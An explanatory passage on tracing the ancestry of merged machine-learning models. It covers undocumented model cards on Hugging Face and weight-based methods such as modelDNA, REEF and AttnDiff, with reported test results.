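Studying what a merged model inherits requires knowing its parents, which are often undocumented. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, analysed more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face. At least 36% had no model card, the page on which the uploader describes a model. Including models whose cards gave no useful information about ancestry, about 60% had no documented origin. The researchers also inspected 500 cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the model's actual parent rather than just the original base model. By that estimate, about a fifth of all models name their parent.

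Existing labels can also be unreliable. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent. The changes tended towards looser licences, sometimes apparently against the terms of the parent's licence. The labels record what uploaders declare, which can differ from what a model inherited.

The weights themselves are a better source. In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues took three unrelated image models and averaged each pair in equal shares. They fine-tuned five models from each of the three originals and each of the three averages. They then measured the cosine similarity between the weights of each average's descendants and those of each original's descendants, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

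| Parents of the merged model | Similarity to ImageNet model | Similarity to DINO model | Similarity to MAE model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and DINO | 0.976 | 0.192 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet and MAE | 0.847 | −0.0002 | 0.524 |
| DINO and MAE | −0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

The method identified both parents every time, even after fine-tuning. But an equal average of two models was much more similar to one parent than to the other, probably because the three models' weights differ in magnitude. When two unrelated sets of weights are averaged, the result points mostly in the direction of the set with the larger magnitude. A similarity of 0.192 therefore doesn't mean that the DINO model had a small share in the merge.

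This was also an easy case, because the three models had nothing in common. Most real merges combine fine-tunings of one base model, whose weights are almost identical. Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent developers, deal with this by subtracting the base model first. If $x_0$ is a sample of the base model's weights, $x_i$ the corresponding sample from candidate parent $i$, and $y$ the sample from the merged model, then

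$$y-x_0\;\approx\;\sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i-x_0),$$

and the method finds the shares $\beta_i$ that fit best. The terms in brackets are samples of the candidates' task vectors, which usually point in nearly unrelated directions and are therefore easy to tell apart.

In an invented example with two weights, the base model has (0.20, 0.50), parent A has (0.30, 0.50) and parent B has (0.20, 0.60). A merged model with (0.27, 0.53) has moved 70% of the way along A's change and 30% of the way along B's, so the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. Someone with only the merged weights could not work out these shares, because averaging destroys the parents' values, but someone who also has the candidate parents can.

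The method, called modelDNA, reads about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights instead of the full 15 gigabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B was a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunings in which the parents' shares changed from layer to layer. For its attention weights, the recovered shares had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones. For Monarch-7B, made from three parents with DARE and TIES, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

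Even so, the program labelled Monarch-7B ambiguous rather than a merge. It measures how much better a mixture fits than the best single parent, on a scale where an exact merge scores close to 1. A model that is not a merge still scores about 0.25, because adding a second candidate always improves the fit a little, so the developers require at least 0.30. Monarch-7B scored 0.219, largely because DARE had randomly dropped many weight changes. The threshold guards against false accusations but misses some real merges.

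The method's result also depends on the list of candidates. When the list for AlphaMonarch-7B included Monarch-7B, from which it descends, the method correctly assigned Monarch-7B the whole share. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the method divided the share among them and gave one grandparent 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than a merge recipe.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) uses other members of a model family as "witnesses" to decide which of two related models came first. It placed merges after the family's root model in about 96% to 97% of tests with one witness, and in 97.5% to 100% with all witnesses. It doesn't identify the models that were merged.

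*REEF* (2024) compares models' internal activity on the same inputs. It found similarities above 0.95 between EvoLLM-JP-7B, the merged Japanese mathematics model made by Akiba and colleagues, and each of its three parents. *AttnDiff* (2026), a method based on attention, also reports similarities of at least 0.95. These results are not conclusive evidence of parentage, because all three parents descend from the same base model and a sibling that had no part in the merge might score nearly as high. Subtracting the base model, as modelDNA does, better separates the parents from their relatives.
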